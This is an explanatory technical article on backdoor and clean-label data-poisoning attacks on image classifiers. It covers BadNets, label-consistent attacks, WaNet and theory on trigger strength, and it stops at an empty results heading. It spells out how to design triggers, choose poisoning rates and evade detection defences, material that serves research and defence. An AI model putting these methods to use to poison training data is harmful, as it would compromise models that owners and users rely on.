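# Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks and Near-Boundary Examples with Conflicting Labels

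## Backdoors, labels and how attacks are measured

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it works normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign. When the trigger is present, the model gives an answer that the attacker picked in advance, called the target class. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means inserting altered examples into the data the model learns from.

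In most early attacks, the poisoned examples had wrong labels, which a person inspecting the data could notice. Clean-label attacks use correctly labeled examples, so every poisoned image labeled "bird" shows a bird. This makes the poisoned examples harder to spot, but it also makes the backdoor harder to plant. Researchers have found several ways to overcome this difficulty. One proposed explanation for why some backdoors are stronger is that their poisoned examples lie close to clean examples with different labels. Evaluating that explanation requires some knowledge of how classifiers learn and what "close" means.

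### How a classifier learns from a labelled example

An image classifier computes one score for each class from an image's pixel values. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In an example from *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, softmax turns scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog into probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

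Training compares these probabilities with the label using a loss, a number that is larger when the prediction fits the label worse. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the labelled class. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the label is "chicken" and 2.30 if it is "dog". Training adjusts the weights (the adjustable numbers inside the model) to make the average loss over all training examples as small as possible. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small random batch of examples and computes the gradient, the direction in which to change each weight to lower the loss. It then changes the weights slightly in that direction and repeats the process many thousands of times.

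Badly fitted examples produce larger gradients. If the label is written as a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus that list. With the label "chicken" the gradient is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10), with length 0.39. With the label "dog" it is (0.21, 0.69, −0.90), with length 1.15, about three times as long. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) gives the general rule that, for C classes, the length lies between √(C/(C−1)) · (1 − p) and √2 · (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the labelled class. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the factor 1 − p forces the gradient towards zero as the model grows confident in the right answer.

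How far the weights move also depends on how sensitive the scores are to each weight, so two examples with equal errors can have different effects. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proved that the size of an example's gradient limits how much that example can change the loss on any other example in a single step. They also tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images in each. They scored every training image by the length of its error vector after a few passes through the data, averaged over ten training runs, and discarded the half with the lowest scores. Models trained on the remaining half were slightly more accurate than models trained on everything, so the well-fitted images had evidently contributed little. Gradient size sets only an upper limit, however, and an example with a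 large gradient may still have little effect because the gradients of different examples can cancel.

### Boundaries and features

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. The boundaries are flat in a model that computes each score as a weighted sum of the pixels, but they can be curved in a network with hidden layers. The margin of an example is the score of its labelled class minus the highest competing score. The chicken above has a margin of 1.2, or −1.9 if it is labelled "dog". When the margin is near zero, the two highest scores are almost equal.

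A near-boundary example differs from a hard example, which is one whose label the model predicts poorly. If a model confidently classifies a photograph of a dog as a chicken, the photograph is hard because its loss is high, but it may be deep inside the chicken region. An easy example can also be near a boundary. Adversarial examples are images with small, often invisible changes that make a model misclassify them, and they exist for images that the model had classified correctly and confidently. The original images are easy and have a large margin in the model's scores, but they are a very short distance in pixels from a boundary.

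The distance between two images can be measured in a network's feature space as well as in pixels. Each hidden layer of the network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple non-linear function. The results, called activations, are the image's coordinates in feature space. The last layer draws boundaries that are flat in this space, even if they are curved in pixel space. Two images that look the same to a person may be far apart in feature space, and a bird may be close to a frog. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that exploit this mismatch by searching for an image that stays close to one picture in pixels while moving close to a different picture in features. A claim that two examples are close but have conflicting labels is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the space.

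### A dirty-label backdoor, step by step

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks. In its scenario, a customer pays a malicious company to train a model, then checks the model on held-back images. The company stamps a trigger on copies of randomly chosen training images, gives the copies the label it wants, and trains the network on the copies along with the original training images. Anyone who later puts the trigger on an input gets that label.

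Gu and colleagues first tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every normal image. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. On clean images, the backdoored networks made at most 0.17 percentage points more errors than a network trained without the backdoor. On triggered images, they failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. Checking accuracy on held-back images could not have exposed the attack, because none of them contained the trigger.

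Gu and colleagues then tested the attack on photographs of American road signs, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. The three networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images stayed within three points of the 90.0% achieved by the network without a backdoor. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the sign was classified as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

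Gradient size helps explain why this works so well. A stop sign labeled "speed limit" fits its label very badly, so it produces a large gradient. Nothing in the natural content of the picture supports that label, but the trigger does. Because the trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, learning to respond to it is the easy way to reduce the loss.

In *BadNets* the attacker ran the training and sometimes had to adjust its settings. According to Goldblum and colleagues, Xinyun Chen and colleagues showed in the same year that an attacker can succeed by poisoning the data alone, without controlling the training. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) later reproduced the stamp-and-relabel attack on CIFAR-10 with about 75 poisoned images out of 50,000.

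### When other people check the labels

The method above is a dirty-label attack, and the false labels are its weak point. Tsipras and colleagues hid 100 stamped and relabelled images in the CIFAR-10 training set, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 clean images, and used it to rank the whole set by loss. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, whereas a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. Many of the 20 were plainly mislabelled, and finding just one would lead a careful person to look further.

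A backdoor attack can change only the training labels or only the images. FLIP, which *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) describes, changes only labels, while clean-label attacks change only images. Tsipras and colleagues, who use the term "label-consistent", require every poisoned example to look correctly labelled to a human. In practice, the attacker adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, which is how *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) defines the approach.

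This restriction fits an attacker who can contribute data but has no say over its labels. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls it a "label limit" and gives malware detection as an example: anyone can submit a file to a threat intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or some other outside process determines its label. For images, *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi and Huang, 2018) suggests that an attacker could leave pictures on the web for a data-collection bot to find. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a company that assembles its training set from several outside suppliers, one of them hostile. The attacker cannot touch the training procedure or the model.

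NIST adds that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones, though it considers the threat more realistic. The claim about numbers no longer always holds. Yang and colleagues poisoned 20 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, and the model then classified up to 95.72% of test images with the trigger as the target class. NIST also lists a few documented poisoning incidents, against Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service, but as NIST describes them, none involved a trigger.

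Backdoors differ from other kinds of poisoning in the attacker's goal and in the access the attacker needs after training. Availability attacks aim to make a model worse overall, and the owner can usually detect them by monitoring its accuracy. Targeted poisoning aims at a few inputs fixed in advance. In *Poison Frogs!*, for instance, Shafahi and Huang made a classifier get one particular test image wrong. They needed a single poisoned image when the victim adapted an existing network, and about 50 when it trained a network from scratch. Unlike both of these kinds, a backdoor requires access to the model's inputs after training, because someone has to add the trigger, but it works on inputs the attacker had never seen when preparing the poison. *Poison Frogs!* is therefore a clean-label attack but not a backdoor attack.

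### Success rates, poisoning rates and budgets

Two numbers describe the result of a backdoor attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. A successful attacker leaves it almost unchanged. The attack success rate measures the backdoor itself. Let f be the trained model, T the operation that adds the trigger, t the target class, and (x, y) a test image with its true label. Tsipras and colleagues define

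attack success rate = Pr( f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ).

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. The condition y ≠ t excludes images already in the target class, because classifying a bird as "bird" is not evidence of a backdoor. The formula in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) omits this condition and counts all triggered test images. With ten classes of equal size, a model with no backdoor would then score about 10% if the trigger did not change its predictions, and a rate of 50% with the condition would become about 55% without it. Some attacks apply to a single source class, such as stop signs, and for those the rate covers only triggered images of that class.

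The poisoning rate can mislead in a similar way, because papers report it as a share of either the target class or the whole training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each class, so an attacker who poisons 300 images of the target class has poisoned 6% of that class, or 0.6% of the training set. A clean-label attacker can work only with images of the target class, so on CIFAR-10 the second figure cannot exceed 10%. The gap between the two figures widens with the number of classes. Yang and colleagues report a success rate of over 83% on a 100-class set of photographs after they poisoned 520 images, 0.4% of the total. If the classes are of equal size, that is about 40% of the target class, which is a lot for one contributor to supply.

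Clean-label attacks also have to keep their changes to each image small, or the label would stop looking right. Papers state the largest permitted change as a perturbation budget, ε, and measure it with a norm. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. Take an image of four pixels:

| Change to the four pixels | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm |
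|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | 6 | 3 |

Changing every pixel by 3 can be a larger alteration than changing a single pixel by much more when measured by the ℓ2 norm, but it is smaller by the ℓ∞ norm. A budget is therefore meaningful only with its norm and its pixel scale, since some papers use pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 10/255 on the 0-to-1 scale is the same as a budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. Papers also differ in which changes the budget limits. Yang and colleagues apply it to the trigger, whereas Tsipras and colleagues apply it to changes that they make before they add the trigger.

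### Why a correct label is an obstacle

The simple version of a clean-label attack stamps a trigger on some images of one class and changes nothing else. When Tsipras and colleagues tried it, it mostly failed. Yang and colleagues explain that the trigger has to compete with the natural features of each poisoned image, which already support its label. Suppose an attacker stamps 300 of the CIFAR-10 bird photographs. Once the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.99 on one of them, the factor 1 − p is 0.01, and the image has almost no further effect on the weights. For a stamped frog labeled "bird", to which the model gives a bird probability of 0.01, the factor is 0.99. Early in training the model fits the bird photographs badly too, so their gradients are large for a while. But those gradients strengthen whatever helps to predict "bird", including wings and beaks, which also appear in the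 other 4,700 bird photographs, where the trigger is absent.

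## Why a close pair with different labels strengthens a trigger

A stamped frog labeled "bird" doesn't match its label, and the original photograph may also still be in the training set, labeled "frog". The model then has to give different answers to two nearly identical pictures, and only the stamp tells them apart. *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack* (Peng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) argues that this makes the model fit the trigger heavily, and that this is why dirty-label attacks need so little poison.

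If a model fits every training example, poison creates a stronger backdoor the closer it lies to clean examples with other labels. In other models, this holds only down to a certain distance, and moving the poison even closer weakens the backdoor.

### The two-point argument

Take a clean image x with the source label and a poisoned copy x + αv with the target label. Here v is the direction of the trigger, a list of pixel changes scaled to an ℓ2 length of 1, and α is the trigger strength. The two images are therefore a distance α apart. Suppose a linear model computes a single score, the target class's score minus the source class's, as s(x) = w·x + b, where w·x is a weighted sum of the pixels. It predicts the target class when the score is positive. If the model fits both images with a margin of at least 1, then

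w·x + b ≤ −1 and w·x + α(w·v) + b ≥ 1.

Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives α(w·v) ≥ 2, or

w·v ≥ 2/α.

The slope w·v is how much the score rises for each unit of trigger strength. It must be at least 4 if α is 0.5, and at least 20 if α is 0.1. After training, the attacker can use a different strength. A test trigger of strength 0.5 raises the score by at least 2 in the first case and at least 10 in the second. An ordinary image with a score of −5 would stay in the source class after a rise of 2, but a rise of 10 would take it to +5, well inside the target class.

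A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so one fitted pair would be enough to affect every image. A neural network that fits the pair must also have an average slope of at least 2/α on the straight line between x and x + αv, but its slope can differ elsewhere, so it could memorise one poisoned photograph and ignore the trigger on other images. Attackers therefore put the same trigger on many images, which makes learning a general response to the trigger an easier way to fit them all than memorising each one.

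In a network, the slope may also be small at the triggered image itself. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied this with kernel regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples and matches the behaviour of very wide networks. Suppose a cluster of dirty-label poison lies at distance r from a triggered test image, and similarity fades over a typical distance ℓ. The poison then creates a slope at the test image equal to r/ℓ² times its effect on the score. As r shrinks, the slope goes to zero while the effect stays near its full size, because the score climbs somewhere between the clean image and the triggered one, then levels off. A defender who looks for unusual steepness at triggered images could therefore miss a working backdoor. This cannot happen in the linear model, where steepness and effect rise together.

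Poisoning does not have to supply all of the slope that a close pair requires. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a trigger neutral if it leaves a clean model's predictions unchanged, as a checkerboard in the corner does, and positive if it already moves a clean model towards the target class. If a positive trigger has a slope of 3 before any poisoning, a pair at distance 0.5 requires only 1 more to reach the total of 4.

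### When the model leaves the pair unfitted

The inequality w·v ≥ 2/α holds only if the model fits both images, and fitting a very close pair requires large weights. Training usually includes regularisation, which penalises large weights, commonly by adding λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. A slope of 4 along the trigger adds 8λ to the penalty, and a slope of 20 adds 200λ.

A calculation with one unknown shows the result. Let u be the slope along the trigger, let φ be the poisoned share of the training set, and suppose the natural content of the poisoned images gives them a score of −1. Their new label calls for +1. The trigger raises their score by αu, which leaves a shortfall of 2 − αu. With a squared loss, training minimises

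½φ(2 − αu)² + ½λu²,

and setting the derivative to zero gives

u = 2φα / (λ + φα²).

Without regularisation (λ = 0), the slope is 2/α, as in the two-point argument. With any regularisation, it goes to zero as the pair gets closer. For φ = 0.05 and λ = 1, a pair at distance 0.1 would need a slope of 20, but the formula gives only 0.01. The trigger then lifts the poisoned images from −1 to −0.999, and the model still classifies them as the source class. For these values of φ and λ, the slope is largest, at 0.22, when α is about 4.5.

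Natural variation in clean images has the same effect as regularisation. The corner of a photograph is sometimes bright and sometimes dark, so a model that responds strongly to brightness there makes random errors on clean images. If the clean data have variance s² along the trigger, the expected squared loss rises by ½s²u², and λ in the formula becomes λ + s².

The effect also grows with the number of poisoned images. In Granziol's model, m identical poisoned examples produce a fraction km/(nλ + km) of their greatest possible effect, where n is the size of the training set and k is the similarity of a poisoned example to itself. If k = 1 and nλ = 100, ten poisoned examples produce about 9% of that effect and a thousand produce about 91%.

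Granziol also tried penalising steepness directly, using the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. In the kernel model, this penalty always worsens the fit to the training data. In tests with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and the similar 100-class set CIFAR-100, a stronger penalty lowered the attack success rate but always lowered test accuracy too. Training for 450 passes through the data instead of 90 raised both training accuracy and the poison's effectiveness. One would expect both results if the backdoor depends on how well the model fits the poison.

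### A theory in which the backdoor peaks

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) worked out the trade-off for a whole dataset in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. They asked what happens when an attacker varies the trigger strength during training but must use a fixed strength after training. This is realistic because an attacker can edit training images freely but can only put a sticker of limited size on a stop sign.

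The data come from a Gaussian mixture in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud, one centred at μ and the other at −μ, with the same spread. The attacker takes a share φ of the training set, all from the source class, adds αv to each example and changes its label to the target class. The victim then fits a regularised linear model. The numbers of dimensions and examples are both large, and their ratio is fixed.

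Flynn and colleagues call the average value of w·v the trigger alignment, h(α). It is the slope from the two-point argument. For the squared loss, and a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, they proved that it approaches

h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²),

where A, B and C are positive numbers that depend on the data, the regularisation and the poisoning rate. The formula has the same shape as the one-unknown calculation. When α is small, h grows in proportion to it. When α is large, h falls in proportion to 1/α, as the two-point argument predicts. The peak is at α = √(B/C).

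For a numerical case, let every direction have variance 1, let μ have a squared length of 2, set λ = 1, poison 5% of the training set and assume many samples per dimension. The formula becomes

h(α) = 0.0725α / (2 + 0.04875α²).

Flynn and colleagues also give a formula that calculates the attack success rate by comparing the average score of a triggered source image with the spread of the scores. The last column below shows the result for a test trigger of strength 6.4. Without a trigger, this model would misclassify about 8% of source images as the target class.

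| Training strength α | Slope h(α) | Slope needed to fit the pair, 2/α | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 20 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.035 | 2 | 24% |
| 6.4 (the peak) | 0.116 | 0.31 | 78% |
| 20 | 0.067 | 0.10 | 44% |

Moving the poison closer, from a distance of 20 to 6.4, strengthens the backdoor to its peak, but moving it from 6.4 to 1 removes more than two thirds of the slope. The peak distance is large compared with the 2.8 between the centres of the two classes. It is also more than six standard deviations along the trigger direction, so the most effective poison is an extreme outlier in that direction.

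The distance at which the peak occurs depends on the settings. It rises to about 14 if the attacker poisons 1% of the training set instead of 5%, and falls to about 4.6 at 10%. Removing nearly all the regularisation lowers it only to about 4.5, because the clean data still vary along the trigger. It reaches zero only if both the regularisation and the variance along the trigger vanish, in which case the two-point argument holds at every distance.

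Flynn and colleagues proved that the slope also peaks at a finite strength when the squared loss is replaced by the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy with two classes. After the peak, the slope falls at least as fast as log α/α. A strong training trigger makes the poisoned examples easy to classify, and once the model is confident about them, their gradients are close to zero, like those of well-fitted bird photographs.

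They also proved that, for a given strength, the best trigger direction is the one in which the clean data vary least. That direction is otherwise of little use to the model, and responding to it causes few errors on clean images. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, had reached the same conclusion for Gaussian data by a different route, assuming the trigger is equally strong in training and in use. They added that a trigger of any size can succeed in a direction where the clean data do not vary at all, given enough data. The corner pixel that Gu and colleagues lit up on handwritten digits is an example, because it was dark in every normal image.

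Flynn and colleagues' third result is that clean accuracy rises as the training trigger gets stronger. A weakly triggered frog labelled "bird" is little more than a mislabelled frog, so training on it makes the model worse at telling frogs from birds. With a strong trigger, the model can fit the same example by using the trigger, leaving its treatment of clean frogs almost unchanged. An attacker who places the poison very close to clean examples therefore gets a weak backdoor and a less accurate model.

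The rise in accuracy depends on the amount of data. With many samples per dimension, mislabelled examples shrink the model's scores and their spread by nearly the same factor, so few predictions change. In the worked example, clean accuracy stays between 90.9% and 92.1% at every trigger strength. With fewer samples, random errors in the weights add spread that does not shrink with the scores. For two classes of CIFAR-10, with about three training images per dimension, Flynn and colleagues calculated that these errors account for 19.7% of the variance in the model's output.

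### Tests on photographs

Flynn and colleagues checked the theory on the airplanes and automobiles in CIFAR-10, about 9,600 training images. They poisoned 5% of the training set by adding a trigger to airplanes and relabelling them as automobiles. The trigger was a 2 × 2 pixel square in the top left corner. They trained with 20 trigger strengths between 0 and 1.5 but always tested at 0.5. The trigger changes 12 numbers equally (four pixels in three colours), so a strength of 0.5 changes each by about 37 on the 0-to-255 scale, and a strength of 1.5 by about 110.

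The researchers trained a logistic regression, which is a linear model, and a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, and repeated each experiment 25 times. In both models, the attack success rate rose to a peak within that range and then declined, while clean accuracy rose with the training strength. The logistic regression results also closely matched the theoretical curves. The researchers then repeated both sweeps with other test strengths to check that the shape did not depend on testing at 0.5. In a separate experiment on the ResNet-18, they replaced the corner square with 20 patterns along which the clean images vary by different amounts, and kept the training and test strengths at 0.5. The attack worked best with the patterns along which the clean images vary little.

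The ResNet-18 results are encouraging for the theory, whose proofs cover only linear models. However, they come from a dirty-label attack on one pair of classes at one poisoning rate. They also do not isolate the effect of closeness, because changing the training strength changes the distance between a poisoned image and its original, the visibility of the trigger, and how well the training trigger matches the test trigger. Any of the three could contribute to the peak.

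Flynn and colleagues replaced the original airplanes with the poisoned ones, so the training set did not contain the original of any poisoned image. Peng and colleagues describe the same arrangement in their formal account, although their explanation involves distinguishing a poisoned image from its original. Backdoors evidently do not need such exact pairs. The conflict in these attacks is between a group of triggered airplanes with one label and a group of similar airplanes with the other.

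*Wicked Oddities* (2024) explains the strength of dirty-label attacks without mentioning close pairs. A frog stamped with the trigger and relabelled as a bird shares few features with real birds, so the model cannot use bird features to fit the label and relies on the trigger. On this account, the frog's distance from the birds matters and its closeness to other frogs is incidental. The two explanations are hard to separate in an ordinary dirty-label attack, because a relabelled frog is always both close to other frogs and unlike the birds.

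One could separate them by keeping the trigger, the poisoned images and their labels fixed, and only adding or removing clean images close to the poison. None of the studies discussed so far does this or varies only the distance between conflicting pairs. The sweep by Flynn and colleagues comes closest. Granziol's equations can't settle the question because they omit the interaction between poisoned and clean examples. The two-point argument is mathematically sound for a model that fits its data, but no one has measured how much of the success of real backdoors it explains.

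### Where the conflict lies in a clean-label attack

Pairing an image with a copy that has a trigger and a different label is a dirty-label construction, because someone has to change the copy's label. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) analyses another dirty-label method, in which an attacker relabels examples that were already near a boundary.

In a clean-label attack the carrier image and its poisoned version have the same label, as the formal definition in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) makes explicit. If the original bird photograph stayed in the training set as well, the model would have to satisfy

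w·x + b ≥ 1 and w·x + α(w·v) + b ≥ 1,

and a slope of zero along the trigger would do. The pair exerts no pressure on the model to learn the trigger, however close together the two images are. The nearest images with other labels are ordinary photographs of frogs and airplanes, which differ from a stamped bird in far more than the stamp.

Any useful conflict must therefore lie in feature space. The last layer of a network is linear in its input features, so the two-point argument applies to features as it does to pixels. Suppose a trigger moves the features of a frog photograph by 0.5, and an attacker can make a picture that a person would call a bird but whose features match those of the triggered frog. The training set then contains a correctly labeled frog and, 0.5 away in feature space, a correctly labeled bird. To fit both images with a margin of 1, the last layer must have a slope of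 at least 4 in the direction the trigger moved the frog's features.

The Hidden Trigger attack creates this kind of conflict. According to Goldblum and colleagues, the attacker slightly alters natural images of the target class so that their features come close to those of images carrying the trigger. Abbasi and colleagues trace the underlying idea, feature collision, to the *Poison Frogs!* attack of Shafahi and Huang. Turner and colleagues used adversarially perturbed carriers in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. These can produce a related conflict by moving a bird's features towards another class before the attacker adds the trigger.

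Conflicts in feature space are less dependable than conflicts in pixels. The pixel distance between two training images is fixed before training starts, but the features change whenever the victim trains the whole network. The network may learn to place the altered bird among the other birds again, which removes the conflict. It may also move the two images further apart in feature space, which lets the last layer separate them with a smaller slope. The attacker also has to choose the images before the victim's model exists, so they design the collision on a surrogate model whose features may differ from the victim's.

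The trigger also has to move different images in similar directions in feature space. Adding v changes every image's pixels by the same amount, but it may move a dark frog's features in one direction and a bright frog's in another. A steep slope in the first direction would then have little effect on the bright frog.

If triggered images lie close to the target class in the features of an already backdoored model, that is weak evidence that closeness strengthened the backdoor. Granziol examined a network trained on CIFAR-10 with dirty labels on 1% of the data. Triggered images from all nine other classes had features in a compact region near those of the target class, airplane. Training on the poison should produce this closeness, because a network that has learned to classify these images as airplanes tends to give them the features of airplanes. Testing whether closeness made the backdoor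 stronger would require measuring closeness in a model that had not yet learned the trigger.

### Near-triggers that keep their true labels

In the usual attack, clean images near the poisoned ones teach the model that the trigger matters. An attacker can also create conflicting labels by adding the trigger, or something close to it, to images that keep their true labels. Correctly labeled images with near-triggers teach the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

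A linear model cannot fully learn to separate an exact trigger from the near-triggers around it. Suppose that x + v has the target label, while two near-triggers on the same image, x + v + u and x + v − u, keep the source label. The linear score of x + v is the average of the other two scores, so it cannot be above 1 if both of them are below −1. A neural network can fit all three by bending its decision boundary around the exact trigger.

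*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) used near-triggers to make networks learn the intended trigger, a slight, smooth warping of the whole image that people find hard to see. Networks trained in the ordinary way on warped, relabelled images had high clean accuracy and attack success, but they had learned small pixel-level traces of the processing instead of the warp. Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for the smallest patch that makes a network assign any image to a given class, could easily expose these networks.

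The remedy was a "noise mode". During training, about 10% of the images received the chosen warp and the target label, and about 20% received a randomly altered version of the warp and kept their true labels. Both groups contain traces of warping, so those traces no longer predict the target class, and the network has to use the shape of the particular warp.

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, had earlier applied the idea to triggers that differ from image to image. The attacker trains a second neural network jointly with the classifier to generate a separate trigger for each image. In about 10% of cases, an image receives its own trigger and the target label. In another 10%, it receives a trigger generated for a different image and keeps its true label. Without these mismatched examples, the classifier could learn to associate any generated trigger with the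 target class.

Both attacks produced effective, fairly exact backdoors. The last column gives the share of images with a near-trigger or mismatched trigger that the model still classified correctly.

| Attack | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy with the wrong trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | MNIST | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% |
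| WaNet | GTSRB (German road signs) | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% |
| Input-aware | MNIST | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| Input-aware | CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| Input-aware | GTSRB | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

On CIFAR-10, an altered warp lowered WaNet's accuracy by only 0.6 points, whereas a mismatched trigger lowered the input-aware model's by 6.5 points, so the input-aware backdoor was less exact. In both attacks, the attacker controls the whole training process and delivers a finished model. Someone who can only contribute data would have less control over how precisely the model learns the trigger.

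A model can separate nearly identical images with different labels by changing its output sharply between them. It can't do this when the same triggered images carry different labels, so leaving true labels on some images with the exact trigger makes an intermediate probability its best response. Peng and colleagues aimed for such probabilities because many defences look for the extreme confidence that ordinary triggers produce. They added the trigger to each chosen image but changed its label only with a certain probability, set so that the target class would narrowly win. Adaptive attacks also use "cover images", which carry the trigger but keep their true labels. According to Wang and colleagues, attacks in this family try to reduce the separation between clean and triggered data in feature space, which some defences depend on.

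Peng and colleagues derived a rule for how often an attacker should change an image's label. If a clean model gives the image a target-class probability of a, and the attacker wants the triggered image to have a probability of b, the label should change with probability (b − a)/(1 − a). If b is 0.6, an image that looks nothing like the target class (a = 0) needs a relabelling probability of 60%, while an image on the boundary between two classes (a = 0.5) needs only 20%. The boundary image needs fewer false labels because its target-class probability is already 0.5. The calculation does not assume that the model responds more steeply to the trigger near the boundary. A single trigger planted this way may be too weak to be useful, so Peng and colleagues plant several different triggers and apply them to an image together.

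## Making correctly labelled images hard to classify

In 2018, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry at MIT worked out how to plant a backdoor without false labels. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, they altered the images carrying the trigger so that a model would struggle to recognise them and would learn the trigger instead. They published a revised version in 2019 as *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. Researchers still use the attack as a baseline, usually calling it "label-consistent" or LC.

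### The naive attack

Turner and colleagues first tested the simplest clean-label attack, which stamps the trigger on images of the target class and changes nothing else. The trigger was a three-by-three-pixel black-and-white pattern in the bottom right corner. They used each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn as the target, stamped 20, 75, 300, 1,250 or all 5,000 of its training images, and trained a standard residual network on the full training set.

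The attack was ineffective with fewer than 300 stamped images. Even with 1,250, a quarter of the class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The dirty-label version of the same attack needed about 75 images.

Turner and colleagues blame competition from natural features, and add that the trigger appears in only a small fraction of the class's images. An attacker can't make the trigger much more common without supplying much more data, so the researchers set out to weaken the competition.

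### Two ways to alter a carrier image

Both of their methods alter the carrier image first, then add the trigger and keep the original label.

One method uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which learns to turn short lists of numbers, called latent vectors, into realistic images. Similar vectors produce similar images. Moving gradually from a bird's vector to a frog's therefore produces a series of plausible in-between pictures, whereas averaging the pixels of two photographs would look like a double exposure. A GAN G only converts vectors into images, so the attacker first has to search for the vector whose image best matches a given photograph x₁:

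z₁ = argmin over z of ‖x₁ − G(z)‖₂.

The attacker does the same for a photograph x₂ from another class, and then generates

x = G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂).

At τ = 0 this is the GAN's copy of the bird, and at τ = 1 it is the GAN's copy of the frog. (Both versions of the study print the two weights the other way round, but their figures follow this convention.) Turner and colleagues trained a separate GAN for each pair of classes to improve the copies, but the copies still differed noticeably from the originals.

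The other method uses adversarial perturbations. Attackers normally apply these to an image when a finished model is about to classify it. Here the attacker applies them to training images, using a surrogate model with weights θ:

x_adv = argmax L(x′, y, θ) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

L is the loss, y is the correct label, and the subscript p is the norm, either ℓ2 or ℓ∞. The attacker looks for the image within the perturbation budget that is hardest for the surrogate to classify correctly. The search method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly makes a small change to the pixels in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Whenever the total change exceeds ε, it moves the image back to the nearest point within the budget. Tsipras and colleagues took 100 steps, each 1.5% of ε in length, so the image can reach the edge of the budget in about 67 steps and the remaining steps can move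 it along the edge towards a higher loss.

Raising the loss on a bird photograph means lowering the surrogate's probability for "bird", which raises the total probability of the other classes. The surrogate computes these probabilities from the image's features, so the perturbation must change the features too, moving them away from those of other birds and towards those of frogs or airplanes. Adversarial perturbations often have a similar effect on other networks, so the attacker can hope that the altered bird will also have partly frog-like features in the victim's network.

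A person can still classify the altered image easily because the change is spread thinly over the picture. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 255. The researchers settled on an ℓ2 budget of 300 on that scale, which changes each number by about 5.4 if it is spread evenly. In feature space, a correctly labelled bird then lies close to frogs, which is the kind of conflict the previous section described.

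The choice of surrogate also matters. Turner and colleagues used adversarially trained networks, which are trained on adversarial examples to make them resistant to such examples. Raising the loss of such a network requires changes that make the image resemble another class, at least when the budget is large. Perturbations from an ordinary network worked about as well at an ℓ2 budget of 300. At 600, the two kinds of perturbation differed greatly in effectiveness, which the researchers attribute to that resemblance.

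### Results on CIFAR-10

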